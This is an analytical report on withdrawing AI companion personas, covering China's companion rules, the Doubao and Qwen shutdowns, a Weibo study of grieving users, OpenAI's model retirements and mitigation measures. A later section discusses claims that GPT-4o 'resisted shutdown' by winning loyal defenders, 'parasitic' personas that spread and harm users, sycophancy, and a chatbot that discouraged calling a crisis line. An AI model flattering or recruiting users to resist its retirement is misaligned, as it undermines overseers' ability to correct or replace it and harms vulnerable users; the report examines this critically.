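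The rules allow companions for adults and encourage companionship services for older people. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and show a prominent warning when someone seems too dependent. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent before offering other services of this kind to children under 14.

Two articles of the rules cover what happens when a persona disappears. Users must be able to copy their chat history, and a provider must notify them before it closes a service. But the rules set no minimum notice period, and a provider that cannot give notice in advance need only publish an announcement promptly. Providers have no duty to help users move a persona elsewhere.

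The falling birth rate was reportedly one of the government's main motives. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that officials feared chatbots would keep people from finding partners and having children. The rules themselves mention national security, the public interest and people's legal rights, but not births.

The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a breach harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop registering new users or to suspend the service, which would cost the operator of a large chatbot far more.

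### The Doubao and Qwen shutdowns

Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, let people create "agents" with their own backgrounds, personalities and voices. Many users modelled them on celebrities or game characters, and some on dead relatives or former partners. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, when 26 million people used the app each month. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but there is no newer count of agents. Since some users had made several agents and others had presumably abandoned theirs, it is unclear how many people lost a persona they cared about.

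Tencent closed the personas in its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 4 July Doubao announced that its agents would stop working on 15 July, and Alibaba announced a similar closure for its chatbot Qwen at about the same time. Sixth Tone describes Qwen's shutdown as immediate. Qwen's users had some warning but no grace period after the feature closed. Doubao's users had until 15 October to save their records or transfer their characters to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app for chatting with personas, after which Doubao would permanently delete the agents.

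Because the two apps' servers are not connected, transferring an agent to Maoxiang did not guarantee that its character would stay the same, and users suspected that it would not.

The rules put pressure on both companies but required neither closure. ByteDance sent its users to another persona app, which it would hardly have done if companion chat for adults had become illegal, and smaller companion apps also kept running. More likely, the companies closed custom agents because these were the part of Doubao and Qwen that most clearly offered "sustained emotional interaction", a phrase Just Security calls murky. Without them, each company could better argue that its main product was an exempt assistant.

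A 24-year-old postgraduate called Li had spent about two years talking to an agent based on Scaramouche, a character from the game Genshin Impact, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She credited the agent with helping her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She told Sixth Tone that she understood the commercial and legal pressures, but that the company's decision "effectively ended our relationship".

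Another user, Chen, had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. She exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in about eight months, about 140 a day. She said this became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on a third platform. Neither version felt the same to her, and she said she would gladly pay if Doubao brought the original back.

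Chen's case supports both sides. She was the kind of user the rules aim to protect, and she says the agent harmed her. But the withdrawal also caused her grief, and it did not end the behaviour, because she immediately looked for replacements. Some parents were relieved that young children would lose their AI companions.

As of 2 September, Doubao's feature was still closed and there was no sign that Qwen had restored its own. ByteDance had less freedom to reverse its decision than OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because bringing the agents back would have put Doubao more clearly under the new rules. ByteDance did give users three months to move, which was a concession of sorts, but it had offered this from the start.

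### What users posted on Weibo

*After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) is one of the few studies to follow the same accounts through a withdrawal, in this case the Doubao closure. It collected 5,372 relevant posts by 1,033 accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo, written between 15 June and 26 July. It focused on the 114 accounts that had posted both in the 11 days between the announcement and the closure and in the 12 days starting with the closure. These accounts wrote 3,498 of the posts.

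Ling and Zou found relational language, such as talk of companionship, intimacy, shared history or saying goodbye, in 27.5% of the 114 accounts' posts before the closure and 23.5% after it. They also recorded whether each post mentioned any of six responses to the loss. They then examined whether accounts that used more relational language before the closure mentioned each response more or less often afterwards. The last column below shows the results, adjusted for how much each account had posted and how often it had already mentioned the same response.

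| Response | Posts after the closure | Share | Change in odds for each extra 10 percentage points of relational language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Doubao to keep or restore the service, or protesting | 791 | 44% | +13% |
| Saving chats or settings | 290 | 16% | +15% |
| Moving the persona elsewhere | 199 | 11% | +8% (not significant) |
| Rebuilding the persona | 45 | 2.5% | +51% |
| Using another AI service instead | 16 | 0.9% | +27% |
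| Continuing to use the agent | 13 | 0.7% | −18% (not significant) |

Users who had used more relational language before the closure were more likely to write later about saving records or rebuilding the persona. The effects are modest in absolute terms. For a typical user, a 10-percentage-point increase in relational language would correspond to a rise in the share of posts about saving records from 16% to about 18%, and in the share about rebuilding from 2.5% to nearly 4%.

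These two links remained in all the researchers' checks on posting volume. The link with protest disappeared when they left out the six most prolific accounts, and the link with using another service disappeared when they required at least two posts from each account in each period. The result for rebuilding also depends on few accounts, since only 17 of the 114 mentioned it after the closure.

Hardly anyone wrote about switching to another AI service that could do the same job, while more than ten times as many posts discussed moving the persona. This is what one would expect from people who wanted a particular character back. Yet 51 of the 114 accounts used no relational language before the closure, so many of those who posted about it may have had other reasons for posting, or may not have expressed their feelings in public.

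The study can't show that attachment caused people to save or rebuild anything. Ling and Zou had hoped to measure relational language before the announcement, but found only three such posts from that period, so their starting point is how people wrote after learning that the agents were going. Someone who posted a farewell on 6 July and a plan to rebuild on 16 July may have been expressing the same distress twice. The researchers also counted posts rather than actions. A post could count towards rebuilding if it only discussed whether rebuilding was possible, and reposts and news reports counted too.

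The 114 accounts also don't represent Doubao's users. They wrote an average of 15 posts each before the closure, and one wrote 222. Another 578 accounts posted before the closure but not after it, with an average of 1.7 posts each. On average, 35% of their posts used relational language, compared with 26% for the accounts in the study, so the people who stopped posting were, if anything, more inclined to write about the agents as companions. They may have rebuilt their agents, moved on or grieved in private. Most users presumably never posted about the closure.

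The searches could also have inflated some of the shares, because they included terms for saving, moving and keeping agents. Ling and Zou acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to active public posters.

They also looked for signs that people adapted over time. The average share of an account's posts that described or proposed an action fell from 67% to 59% after the closure, but the share rose for 33 accounts, fell for 52 and stayed the same for 29. Part of the drop may be because people had already saved what they wanted. Twelve days is too short to tell whether anyone recovered.

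### Soulmate and Character.AI

The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, and Jaime Banks studied its users in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Her participants described their own experiences, so her study is better evidence of what people did than a search of public posts. According to Ling and Zou's summary of her findings, some users recreated their companions on other services, and some saved material or changed how they socialised. Doubao's users discussed several of the same responses three years later, in a different country and after losing a different product. This suggests that these responses are common among attached users, though neither study shows how common.

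In November 2025, Character.AI, an app where people talk to user-made characters, ended open-ended chats for users under 18 but not for adults. It was already facing a lawsuit that Megan Garcia had filed in October 2024, accusing the company of causing the death of her 14-year-old son. He had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. Soon after she sued, Futurism's reporters found many characters on the app devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged them from contacting a crisis line, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

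An age restriction is easier to defend than a restriction on everyone, because few people would argue that a 14-year-old has a right to a virtual partner. But it may be just as painful for the teenagers who lose one. An age restriction also requires knowing who is a minor, which is difficult even in China, where a child can register with an adult's identity or phone number.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that usually lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The filing itself did not remove any characters, but they could be lost if the company can no longer pay to run them. Users can put pressure on a company that chooses to withdraw a persona, but protest would be of little use in that case.

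### ChatGPT after GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. It had presented GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as warmer successors to GPT-4o, so the removal affected people who had followed its advice. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. On 28 May the company gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for the reasoning model o3, without explaining the difference. Only paying users could still choose either model, and only through the settings.

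OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and removed it from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 14 October, less than six months later, with no legacy access in either. Developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI told ChatGPT and Codex users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026) reported a large number of comments under the announcement and compared the change to a forced relocation. Its own objections were mostly practical, including the higher cost of newer models that use more computation to answer.

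People who moved to GPT-5.6 Sol soon faced losing that model too. On 23 November, 40 days after GPT-5.5 disappeared, OpenAI announced that it aimed to retire Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, with a few exceptions elsewhere (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that some users called the retirement "painful" and thought the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse.

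The retirement of ChatGPT's older voices resembles the loss of GPT-4o more closely, because users keep their past conversations but lose the character they talked to. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December and move their users to a newer mode, GPT-Live. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that, according to OpenAI, nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live, and voice use has almost doubled since its release. Advanced voice will remain for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them. Past voice chats will stay in users' histories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

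A voice can be a large part of that character. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) lists the original voices by name and temperament, describing Arbor as easygoing and Cove as composed. It asks OpenAI to keep them alongside the new mode, citing work, education and accessibility rather than companionship. Other users were more personal, including the one quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*.

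Protest over these later withdrawals was probably smaller than the outcry over GPT-4o. TechRadar described those objecting to the voice change as a small but very vocal part of the ChatGPT community. But that is a reporter's impression, and the main studies of ChatGPT protest do not measure these cases. De Freitas and colleagues compared only posts from around August 2025. Wu's collection covers posts about keeping GPT-4o and ends in March 2026, before all of these retirements except GPT-5.1's.

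Several things could explain a smaller reaction. GPT-4o was the default for over a year, and free users had it too, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was available only on paid plans and will have lasted less than six months when it is withdrawn. People had less time to become attached to it. Some of those most likely to protest may also have left ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and others may have learned not to rely on one model.

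### Notice and reversal

The table compares the cases with known dates. The last two withdrawals have not yet taken effect.

| What users lose | Who decided | Notice | What the company offered | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao's agents, July 2026 | ByteDance, under new state rules | 11 days | Three months to save records or move to Maoxiang | Not by 2 September |
| Qwen's personas, July 2026 | Alibaba, under the same rules | About 10 days | No further time after the closure | Not by 2 September |
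| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | OpenAI | 30 days | Newer models | No |
| o3, August 2026 | OpenAI | 90 days | Newer models | No |
| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | OpenAI | At least 10 days | GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra | No |
| ChatGPT's older voice modes, December 2026 | OpenAI | 31 days | GPT-Live | Still to come |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | OpenAI | 30 days | GPT-6.2 | Still to come |

None of the withdrawals above is known to have been reversed, unlike Replika's filter and the first removal of GPT-4o. The same is true of the second removal of GPT-4o, which came with 15 days' notice.

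Advance notice could help a company avoid reversing a withdrawal, because users have time to save what they want and cannot complain that the change came without warning. But the companies that did not reverse their withdrawals also had other advantages. Chinese companies could cite a law, and most of the later ChatGPT models had not been available long enough to build a following like GPT-4o's. Doubao is the most useful case for separating these explanations, because its users were plainly attached and had only 11 days' notice. It differs from Replika and the first removal of GPT-4o mainly in that the company was under pressure from the state.

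## Does attachment make withdrawal infeasible?

ByteDance closed Doubao's agents and kept them closed even though many users were attached to them, so attachment does not always stop a withdrawal. Whether it ever makes one infeasible depends partly on what "infeasible" means.

### Four senses of feasible

A withdrawal is technically feasible if the developer can switch the persona off. Luka, OpenAI and ByteDance could all do this because they ran the models on their own servers, and users' attachment didn't change that. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, as campaigners have asked, it would lose this ability.

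The developer must also be able to afford the withdrawal, and Luka risked much more than OpenAI. Roughly 150,000 subscribers were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, and each paid $69.99 a year, or about $10.5 million in total, so in the worst case Luka could have lost more than half of its subscription income. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, the people who still chose the model each day made up perhaps 2% to 5% of subscribers.

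A developer may be able to switch off a persona and survive the loss of income, but still be unwilling to do so. It may want to keep the revenue, fear bad publicity or sympathise with its users. This unwillingness can disappear quickly, for example after a lawsuit or a government order.

Finally, a developer may withdraw a persona but fail to make the withdrawal last. Luka gave existing customers their old companions back after seven weeks, and OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o after about a day. These two reversals are the main evidence that attachment can make a withdrawal fail, although both companies could have kept the withdrawal in place and chose not to.

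### The argument

Hiroki Naito comes close to making the full argument in *The GPT-4o Shock*. Naito's main idea is that attachment narrows the "governance window", the period in which a company or regulator can still change a system before too many people are attached to it. Naito expects companies to keep some models for longer than makes technical sense, and thinks that changing them can become "politically or psychologically infeasible". The argument has six steps:

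1. Users become attached to a persona quickly.
2. Withdrawing the persona hurts them.
3. Users who are hurt protest.
4. Their protest is costly to the developer.
5. To avoid that cost, the developer delays the withdrawal or reverses it.
6. A withdrawal that is needed for safety may therefore not happen in time.

Naito's own data are mostly about how people reacted. Naito coded 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 with the help of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English ones. Naito also compared four changes to AI products. The two that involved a companion-like persona, Replika's filter and the removal of GPT-4o, produced something like grief. When the image generator Stable Diffusion added safety filters, and when GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5, people mainly complained about creative limits, accuracy or cost.

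Four cases rated by one person can't establish a rule. The study also didn't measure what OpenAI or any regulator could still do. Its data end the day after OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back, so they can't show whether withdrawal had become permanently infeasible, and OpenAI did remove the model six months later.

### From attachment to protest

Research suggests that people usually bond with chatbots gradually, so a developer can find an obvious fault before users become attached. OpenAI recognised the flattery in its April 2025 update within three days, before anyone had time to grow fond of that version. Subtler faults can easily take longer to find than attachment takes to form. Problems with delusion and dependence are harder to spot, and GPT-4o had been out for over a year by the time OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of these problems.

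A developer could in theory watch for attachment and act before it spreads. In his post of 11 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" people's attachment to models for about a year, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). But a few days later he told reporters that the company had not considered the relationships some users had formed with GPT-4o. Both statements could be true if the people who tracked attachment did not plan the launch. Either way, OpenAI knew that people were getting attached and still removed the model without warning.

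There is good evidence that withdrawing a persona hurts some users, although nobody knows how many. Keeping it may hurt them too. Chen, the Doubao user who had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend, said the agent made her cling to the past. Yet she joined a campaign for users' rights when Doubao closed the feature. People react to the loss they feel at the time, so the possible harm of keeping a persona does little to weaken the argument that attachment makes withdrawal infeasible.

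It is less certain that attachment drives the protests. A campaign website, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, summarises an analysis of the same 61,846 Keep4o posts that Wu studied. Of the 41,085 posts with a clear main theme, 44% were about the company's power over its models and its decisions to retire them. Another 38% were about the model's value and what it was like to use, including complaints about safety routing. The campaigners have an interest in showing that they are more than heartbroken users, and a grieving user may also write about accountability. Still, many of the posts could have come from people with no particular bond to GPT-4o.

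These other protesters probably made a large difference. OpenAI gave way in August 2025, when they were complaining alongside attached users, but not in February 2026, after it had dealt with most of the other protesters' complaints. Attached users seem to be the most persistent protesters, but they may need the support of ordinary dissatisfied customers to force a company to give way.

### From protest to delay

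Neither company has published what the protests cost it. Kuyda said that Luka accepted a small dip in revenue, and the number of people who cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions is unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that he wished in theory that the company had kept GPT-4o withdrawn, but that OpenAI had "little choice" given the reaction.

OpenAI was probably under less pressure to restore GPT-4o than its reversal suggests. Its business was growing quickly, and it could most likely have withstood several weeks of bad publicity. But it was still running GPT-4o for developers, so giving in was easy. The reversal shows that OpenAI didn't think this withdrawal was worth a fight, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if much more were at stake.

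Protest can cost a company more revenue when users can switch to a competitor. One programmer whom Mowshowitz quotes threatened to move to Anthropic's app because GPT-5 was making him less productive. Someone attached to GPT-4o has less bargaining power, because no rival offers the same persona. Once OpenAI withdraws the persona, though, that person also has less reason to keep paying OpenAI.

The clearest sign of delay comes from autumn 2025. A Chinese-language press release from the #keep4o community, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, says Altman admitted on 14 October that the September routing had been too restrictive. In a livestream on 29 October, he reportedly said OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. When a user asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting, he answered yes. On 6 November, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned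 and that he hoped it would die soon.

The press release is partisan, and its claim that Altman was trying to prevent cancellations over the holidays is speculation. But it gives dates and the minute of the livestream when he said yes. If it is accurate, OpenAI was reassuring users about the future of a model that at least one of its employees wanted removed. OpenAI announced the model's retirement exactly three months after the livestream.

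OpenAI gave a more flattering explanation, that subscribers needed more time and that their feedback improved later models. This may well be true, but it still means that GPT-4o stayed available because users preferred it. If nobody had missed the model, OpenAI would have had no reason to bring it back in August.

The last step of the argument, that a withdrawal needed for safety may come too late, is mostly untested. Luka's reversal is the closest example. In February 2023, Kuyda argued that the company couldn't keep users safe while giving them access to unfiltered models, but in March she offered existing users the earlier version. Either Luka had decided that the risk was acceptable for those users, or it gave up a safety measure it still believed in. OpenAI likewise kept offering GPT-4o for months after admitting some of the model's faults. There is no public evidence on whether the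 extra months of access harmed anyone.

### Why "infeasible" is too strong

Both reversals were partial. OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for free users, who made up 98% of ChatGPT users according to Mowshowitz, so most users remained without it. Luka at first restored erotic roleplay only for people who had joined Replika before February 2023. The only users still without it were later customers, who had never had the old persona, and users in Italy, where the app was still blocked.

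The users who regained their persona were more likely than most to be attached to it, and if the persona was harmful, they were probably also the ones at greatest risk. Luka's cut-off date at least kept the group with access from growing, but OpenAI let anyone who paid $20 a month return to GPT-4o or start using it.

The second removal of GPT-4o is a better reason to doubt that attachment makes withdrawal infeasible. It went ahead even though users had flooded a livestream, written open letters and signed petitions, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*. A week before the removal, a host of the TBPN podcast told Altman during a live recording that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't offer to keep the model. He replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more, Fortune reported.

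A determined company can evidently withdraw a persona despite users' attachment to it, but the second removal of GPT-4o came 190 days after the first. A delay that long is only an inconvenience when a company is replacing an old product. It could be disastrous if a persona were doing serious harm every week.

Governments can also order withdrawals that companies would rather avoid. Luka blocked Replika in Italy when the Garante told it to, and Doubao and Qwen closed their custom personas as China's new rules came into force. Neither government is known to have backed down because users protested. An order may make it easier for a company to resist protests, because it can blame the government.

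Governments also face limits. China's rules took effect three months after they were issued, and Italy's order did not protect users elsewhere. Elected governments must also consider that attached users can vote. Italy's order concerned data protection and children, and affected a fairly small app. No elected government has yet tried to take a popular persona away from tens of millions of adults, so it is hard to say how one would cope with the reaction.

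A company might act differently if the danger were obvious. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that Altman called the April version "too sycophantic and annoying", and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If a model were helping criminals break into its users' bank accounts, its developer would have strong reason to withdraw it at least as fast, and many attached users would probably accept the decision.

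The dangers of an emotionally engaging persona are usually more gradual and easier to dispute. In a press release of 10 February 2026, the #keep4o community argued that OpenAI had sold GPT-4o as a companion from the beginning, citing a post in which Altman wrote "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The campaigners said that OpenAI was now calling the bond dangerous to justify removing the model, and that the industry was treating users' grief as a mental illness. Someone who believes this is likely to see any safety warning as an excuse. Users also protested against Replika's filter, the September router and the closure of Doubao's agents, despite the legal and safety grounds for these changes.

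A persona's popularity can also hide its faults from the developer, as it did before the April launch. OpenAI admitted the mistake, but Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that he could find no specific commitment not to repeat it. OpenAI did promise to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, which partly addresses his complaint. But people attached to a model will tend to rate it highly whether or not it is good for them.

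The evidence suggests that user attachment has made companies less willing, but not unable, to withdraw a persona. Attachment helped keep GPT-4o available for another six months, but OpenAI eventually withdrew it. The more realistic danger is that a developer waits too long to withdraw a persona.

### How delay can change the decision

Suppose that a developer compares the harm it expects from keeping a persona with the cost of withdrawing it. It withdraws the persona when

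H > F + cN

where H is the expected harm of continuing, F is the fixed cost of the withdrawal, N is the number of attached users, and c is the average cost that each of them imposes by cancelling, complaining or needing support. As more people become attached, N increases and so does the cost of withdrawing.

The following numbers are invented. A company suspects that its companion model has a fault, and expects $10 million of harm if it keeps the model for another year. Withdrawing it would cost $1 million plus $20 for each attached user. The model gains 100,000 attached users a month.

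| | Month 2 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Expected harm of continuing for a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of withdrawing | $5 million | $13 million |
| Decision | Withdraw | Keep |

In month 2 the company should withdraw the model, but it spends four months investigating instead and finds that its original estimate of the harm was exactly right. By then a withdrawal would cost $3 million more than the harm it would prevent, so the company keeps the model. Withdrawal stops being worthwhile when the number of attached users reaches 450,000, two and a half months into the investigation.

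This result depends on the expected harm staying the same while the number of attached users triples. That is plausible if the fault mainly threatens outsiders, as a weakness that helps criminals might, but much less plausible if it harms the attached users themselves. If the expected harm were $50 for each attached user, it would rise from $10 million in month 2 to $30 million in month 6, and the case for withdrawal would get stronger. Emotional dependence harms the attached users, so delay should not reverse the decision as easily as Naito suggests.

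But a company may count only the harm it will have to pay for. If it expects lawsuits, fines and bad publicity to cost it $10 for every $50 of harm, it counts $2 million in month 2 and $6 million in month 6, and keeps the model both times. Its users would be better protected if courts and regulators made it pay for more of the harm. A company that cared about its users for their own sake would count all the harm, though it would also have to add their grief to the cost of withdrawing the model.

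The comparison also depends on how far ahead the company looks. Protest tends to fade, but the harm continues as long as the model stays available. Over two years, the $10 million of harm in the original example becomes $20 million, which is more than the cost of withdrawing even in month 6. A company that worries mainly about the next few months is more likely to keep putting off the withdrawal.

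Withdrawal can also become more feasible over time, as it did with GPT-4o. Between August 2025 and February 2026, plaintiffs filed at least eight lawsuits over what they said the model had done, which increased the expected cost of keeping it. Meanwhile, most users moved to newer models, so removing it would affect fewer people. OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because better replacements existed and users had moved to them, and those reasons might have been enough without the lawsuits.

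### Models that gain defenders

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, an account called AI NotKillEveryoneism Memes described it as the first AI to have survived "by creating loyal soldiers who defended it". Mowshowitz reproduced the post in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. The plainest reading is that users charmed by a model will fight its removal. But "creating loyal soldiers" also suggests that GPT-4o won users over on purpose.

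In *abramdemski's Shortform*, a series of short posts, AI safety researcher Abram Demski similarly claimed that GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, because users it had "brainwashed" got it back online. He was partly repeating the language of someone who had told him a story about AI-induced delusions. A commenter objected that Demski was confusing two possibilities. One was that GPT-4o had deliberately worked across many conversations to keep itself running, and the other was that people liked a flattering model and protested when they lost it.

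Demski conceded that he had not been careful about the distinction, and thought GPT-4o's flattery probably explained most of what had happened. He still thought the episode showed that an AI can have this effect on people, and that a more capable system might one day use it deliberately. That worry is reasonable, but there is no good evidence that GPT-4o did so deliberately.

The model may have contributed to the campaign without planning anything. As another commenter pointed out, GPT-4o tended to support whatever a user wanted, and some users wanted to save GPT-4o, so it could help them write petitions, posts and letters. Roon said he had received quite a few messages asking for the model's return, and that GPT-4o had clearly written many of them. He was judging by style, which isn't proof, and people who use ChatGPT for most of their writing would naturally use it for this too. Even so,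 OpenAI may have faced more protest than users would have produced without the model's help.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, for people who had become absorbed in a persona that presented itself as conscious. Some of these people went on to spread the persona's messages or campaign for AI rights. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it spreads in this way and also harms the user. She doesn't object to people simply thinking of an AI as a conscious friend.

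In replies to readers of *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so even 50,000 cases would have been one user in 10,000. A small group can still protest loudly, and the main petition to save GPT-4o has only about 24,000 signatures.

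It is unclear how many of GPT-4o's defenders resembled the people Lopez studied. She looked for extreme cases, so her collection can't show how common they are. She was surprised that sexual or romantic roleplay did not seem to be a factor, according to a passage quoted in *abramdemski's Shortform*. If so, many of those who mourned an AI partner were probably unlike the people she studied.

Readers also disagreed with Lopez about who was responsible. One argued that people who believe an AI is conscious and in danger may just be trying to help it, which would make them misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Another thought the ideas come from users and the model only amplifies them. Lopez accepted that altruism plays a part, but thought many users were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. These explanations are compatible,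 since a user could start with a sincere wish to help and become more convinced because the model keeps agreeing.

Developers may end up selecting models that are good at surviving, even if no model intends to survive. If companies keep the models that people defend and drop the others, the traits that made those models lovable will become more common. In *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, Raymond Douglas asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One natural prediction is that the surviving personas will get better at winning defenders. OpenAI's record so far is evidence against this, since it retired the model with the most devoted following and trained a newer one to direct distressed users to professional help. Companies can also choose not to keep the traits that users love most.

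### Attachment as a reason to withdraw

Some critics see strong attachment as a reason to withdraw a persona. Mowshowitz called GPT-4o "pretty toxic" and said he would be glad to get rid of it. He also quoted a warning to other AI companies from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that boundless devotion from users, though it might sound profitable, brings news stories about psychosis and might one day lead a user to attack a company's offices after an upgrade. He added that these users love a model the company plans to retire within months, not the company's brand.

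On this view, a developer should treat intense attachment as a warning sign and act early, because the attachment may come from flattery or manipulation and withdrawal will be more painful if the company waits. China's rules, which are aimed at emotional dependence and damage to real relationships, reflect a narrower version of this idea.

The main difficulty is that people also get attached to things that are good for them. A commenter on Demski's post argued that GPT-4o may have been more emotionally attuned than GPT-5, and that most of its users may have been better off with it. If so, they would have good reason to be angry at losing it over harm to a small minority. The commenter cited a study of Replika users from when the app used GPT-3, in which several people said without prompting that the chatbot had stopped them from taking their own lives. Such reports can't prove the chatbot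 was responsible, but they are a reason not to assume that attachment is harmful.

Emotional dependence is a better reason to intervene than attachment, but OpenAI estimates that only a small fraction of users show signs of it in a given week. A company that withdrew every well-loved persona to protect those users would deprive many others of something they value.

Withdrawal might not protect the minority either. Chen paid for a new version of her agent on another platform after Doubao closed the original. Mowshowitz quotes a user, xl8harder, who predicted that if OpenAI refused to give people what they wanted from GPT-4o, a more exploitative company would. A careful developer might lose its most vulnerable users to a careless one, although many people would presumably give up before finding a replacement.

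Even Lopez offers people an alternative to deleting a persona that is bad for them. At the top of her post, she invites readers who realise their relationship with an AI is unhealthy, but still care about its persona, to send her the details. She promises to archive them, and hopes to run the personas together in a community if she can get funding.

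## Ways to withdraw a persona with less harm, and what they cost

Archiving personas, as Lopez offers to do, is one way to make a withdrawal easier on users. Researchers and companies have also proposed longer notice, temporary access to the old model, copies of conversations, help moving elsewhere, a formal goodbye and support for people in distress. Nobody appears to have tested any of these in a controlled trial with people losing a persona. The evidence comes from companies' experience, forum posts and psychotherapy, where therapists have long planned for the end of treatment.

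*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a June 2026 paper about mental health apps by Kelly, Moore and colleagues, contains the fullest set of proposals. AI-DICE is their term for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when such an app suddenly closes or gets worse. This includes cases of "zombie AI", their name for an app that still works but whose personality has changed substantially, much as Replika users described.

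Kelly and colleagues classify withdrawals by whether the developer planned them and whether users had time to prepare. OpenAI planned both removals of GPT-4o, but warned users only of the second. Kelly and colleagues drew on published research for their framework, but acknowledge that it still needs validation.

### Advance notice

Notice gives people time to save what they want, try alternatives and say goodbye. Kelly and colleagues recommend a minimum notice period with repeated reminders that explain what will change and what help will remain. They cite a study of counselling in which clients who agreed with their counsellor on when to stop felt better prepared and saw the ending as natural. When the counsellor decided alone, clients were less ready and more often disappointed or worried. If chatbot users react similarly, notice will help only partly, because users still have no say in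 the decision, even with 90 days' warning.

Notice also gives opponents time to organise. In the 15 days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, campaigners revived an old petition and flooded a livestream. But OpenAI still retired the model, and ByteDance still withdrew Doubao's agents, so there is no sign yet that notice makes a withdrawal harder to complete.

OpenAI now retires models so often that it could fairly easily test whether longer notice reduces harm. It could randomly give some subscribers 30 days' notice and others 90, then ask both groups how they felt before and after the model was withdrawn. OpenAI would be retiring the model anyway, so the experiment wouldn't cause anyone to lose a persona.

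### Legacy access

Legacy access is the only one of these measures that lets people keep using the same persona. Kelly and colleagues think continued access may be better than even the best-planned ending. But legacy access is expensive, since each old model adds to the running costs.

Anthropic has accepted that cost for Claude Opus 3, a March 2024 model that paying subscribers can still use, as can developers who apply. Anthropic chose it partly because it was the company's best-aligned model when it came out, and partly because users and staff loved its character, which the company describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. Popularity therefore helped keep the model available, as Naito predicted it would, though Anthropic has not promised to keep other models available in the same way.

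Two limits would make legacy access less risky. A company can close the old model to new users, as Luka did, so that the number of attached users stops growing. It can also set an end date from the start. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said only that OpenAI would watch how much people used it, so subscribers could hope that it would stay for good. With an end date, they would have known that access was temporary and that they had time to adjust.

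### Saving conversations and moving a persona

A company can give users a copy of their past conversations at little cost. Kelly and colleagues suggest adding a summary of the user's goals, the skills they have practised and a plan for coping in a crisis. They think the file might serve as a "transitional object", a psychologist's term for something like a child's comfort blanket.

Export tools have to work when many people need them at once. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition to release the model's weights, alleges that they failed "en masse" when OpenAI retired the model. The petitioners are not neutral, but a rush before a deadline is easy to foresee. A company can reduce the rush by keeping exports open after it withdraws the persona, as ByteDance did for three months.

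Saved conversations can also prolong grief. The user who kept loading old letters and chats into a chatbot, only to watch the companion fail again, relied on such an archive. A chat history is also intimate, and each copy makes it more likely that someone else will read it.

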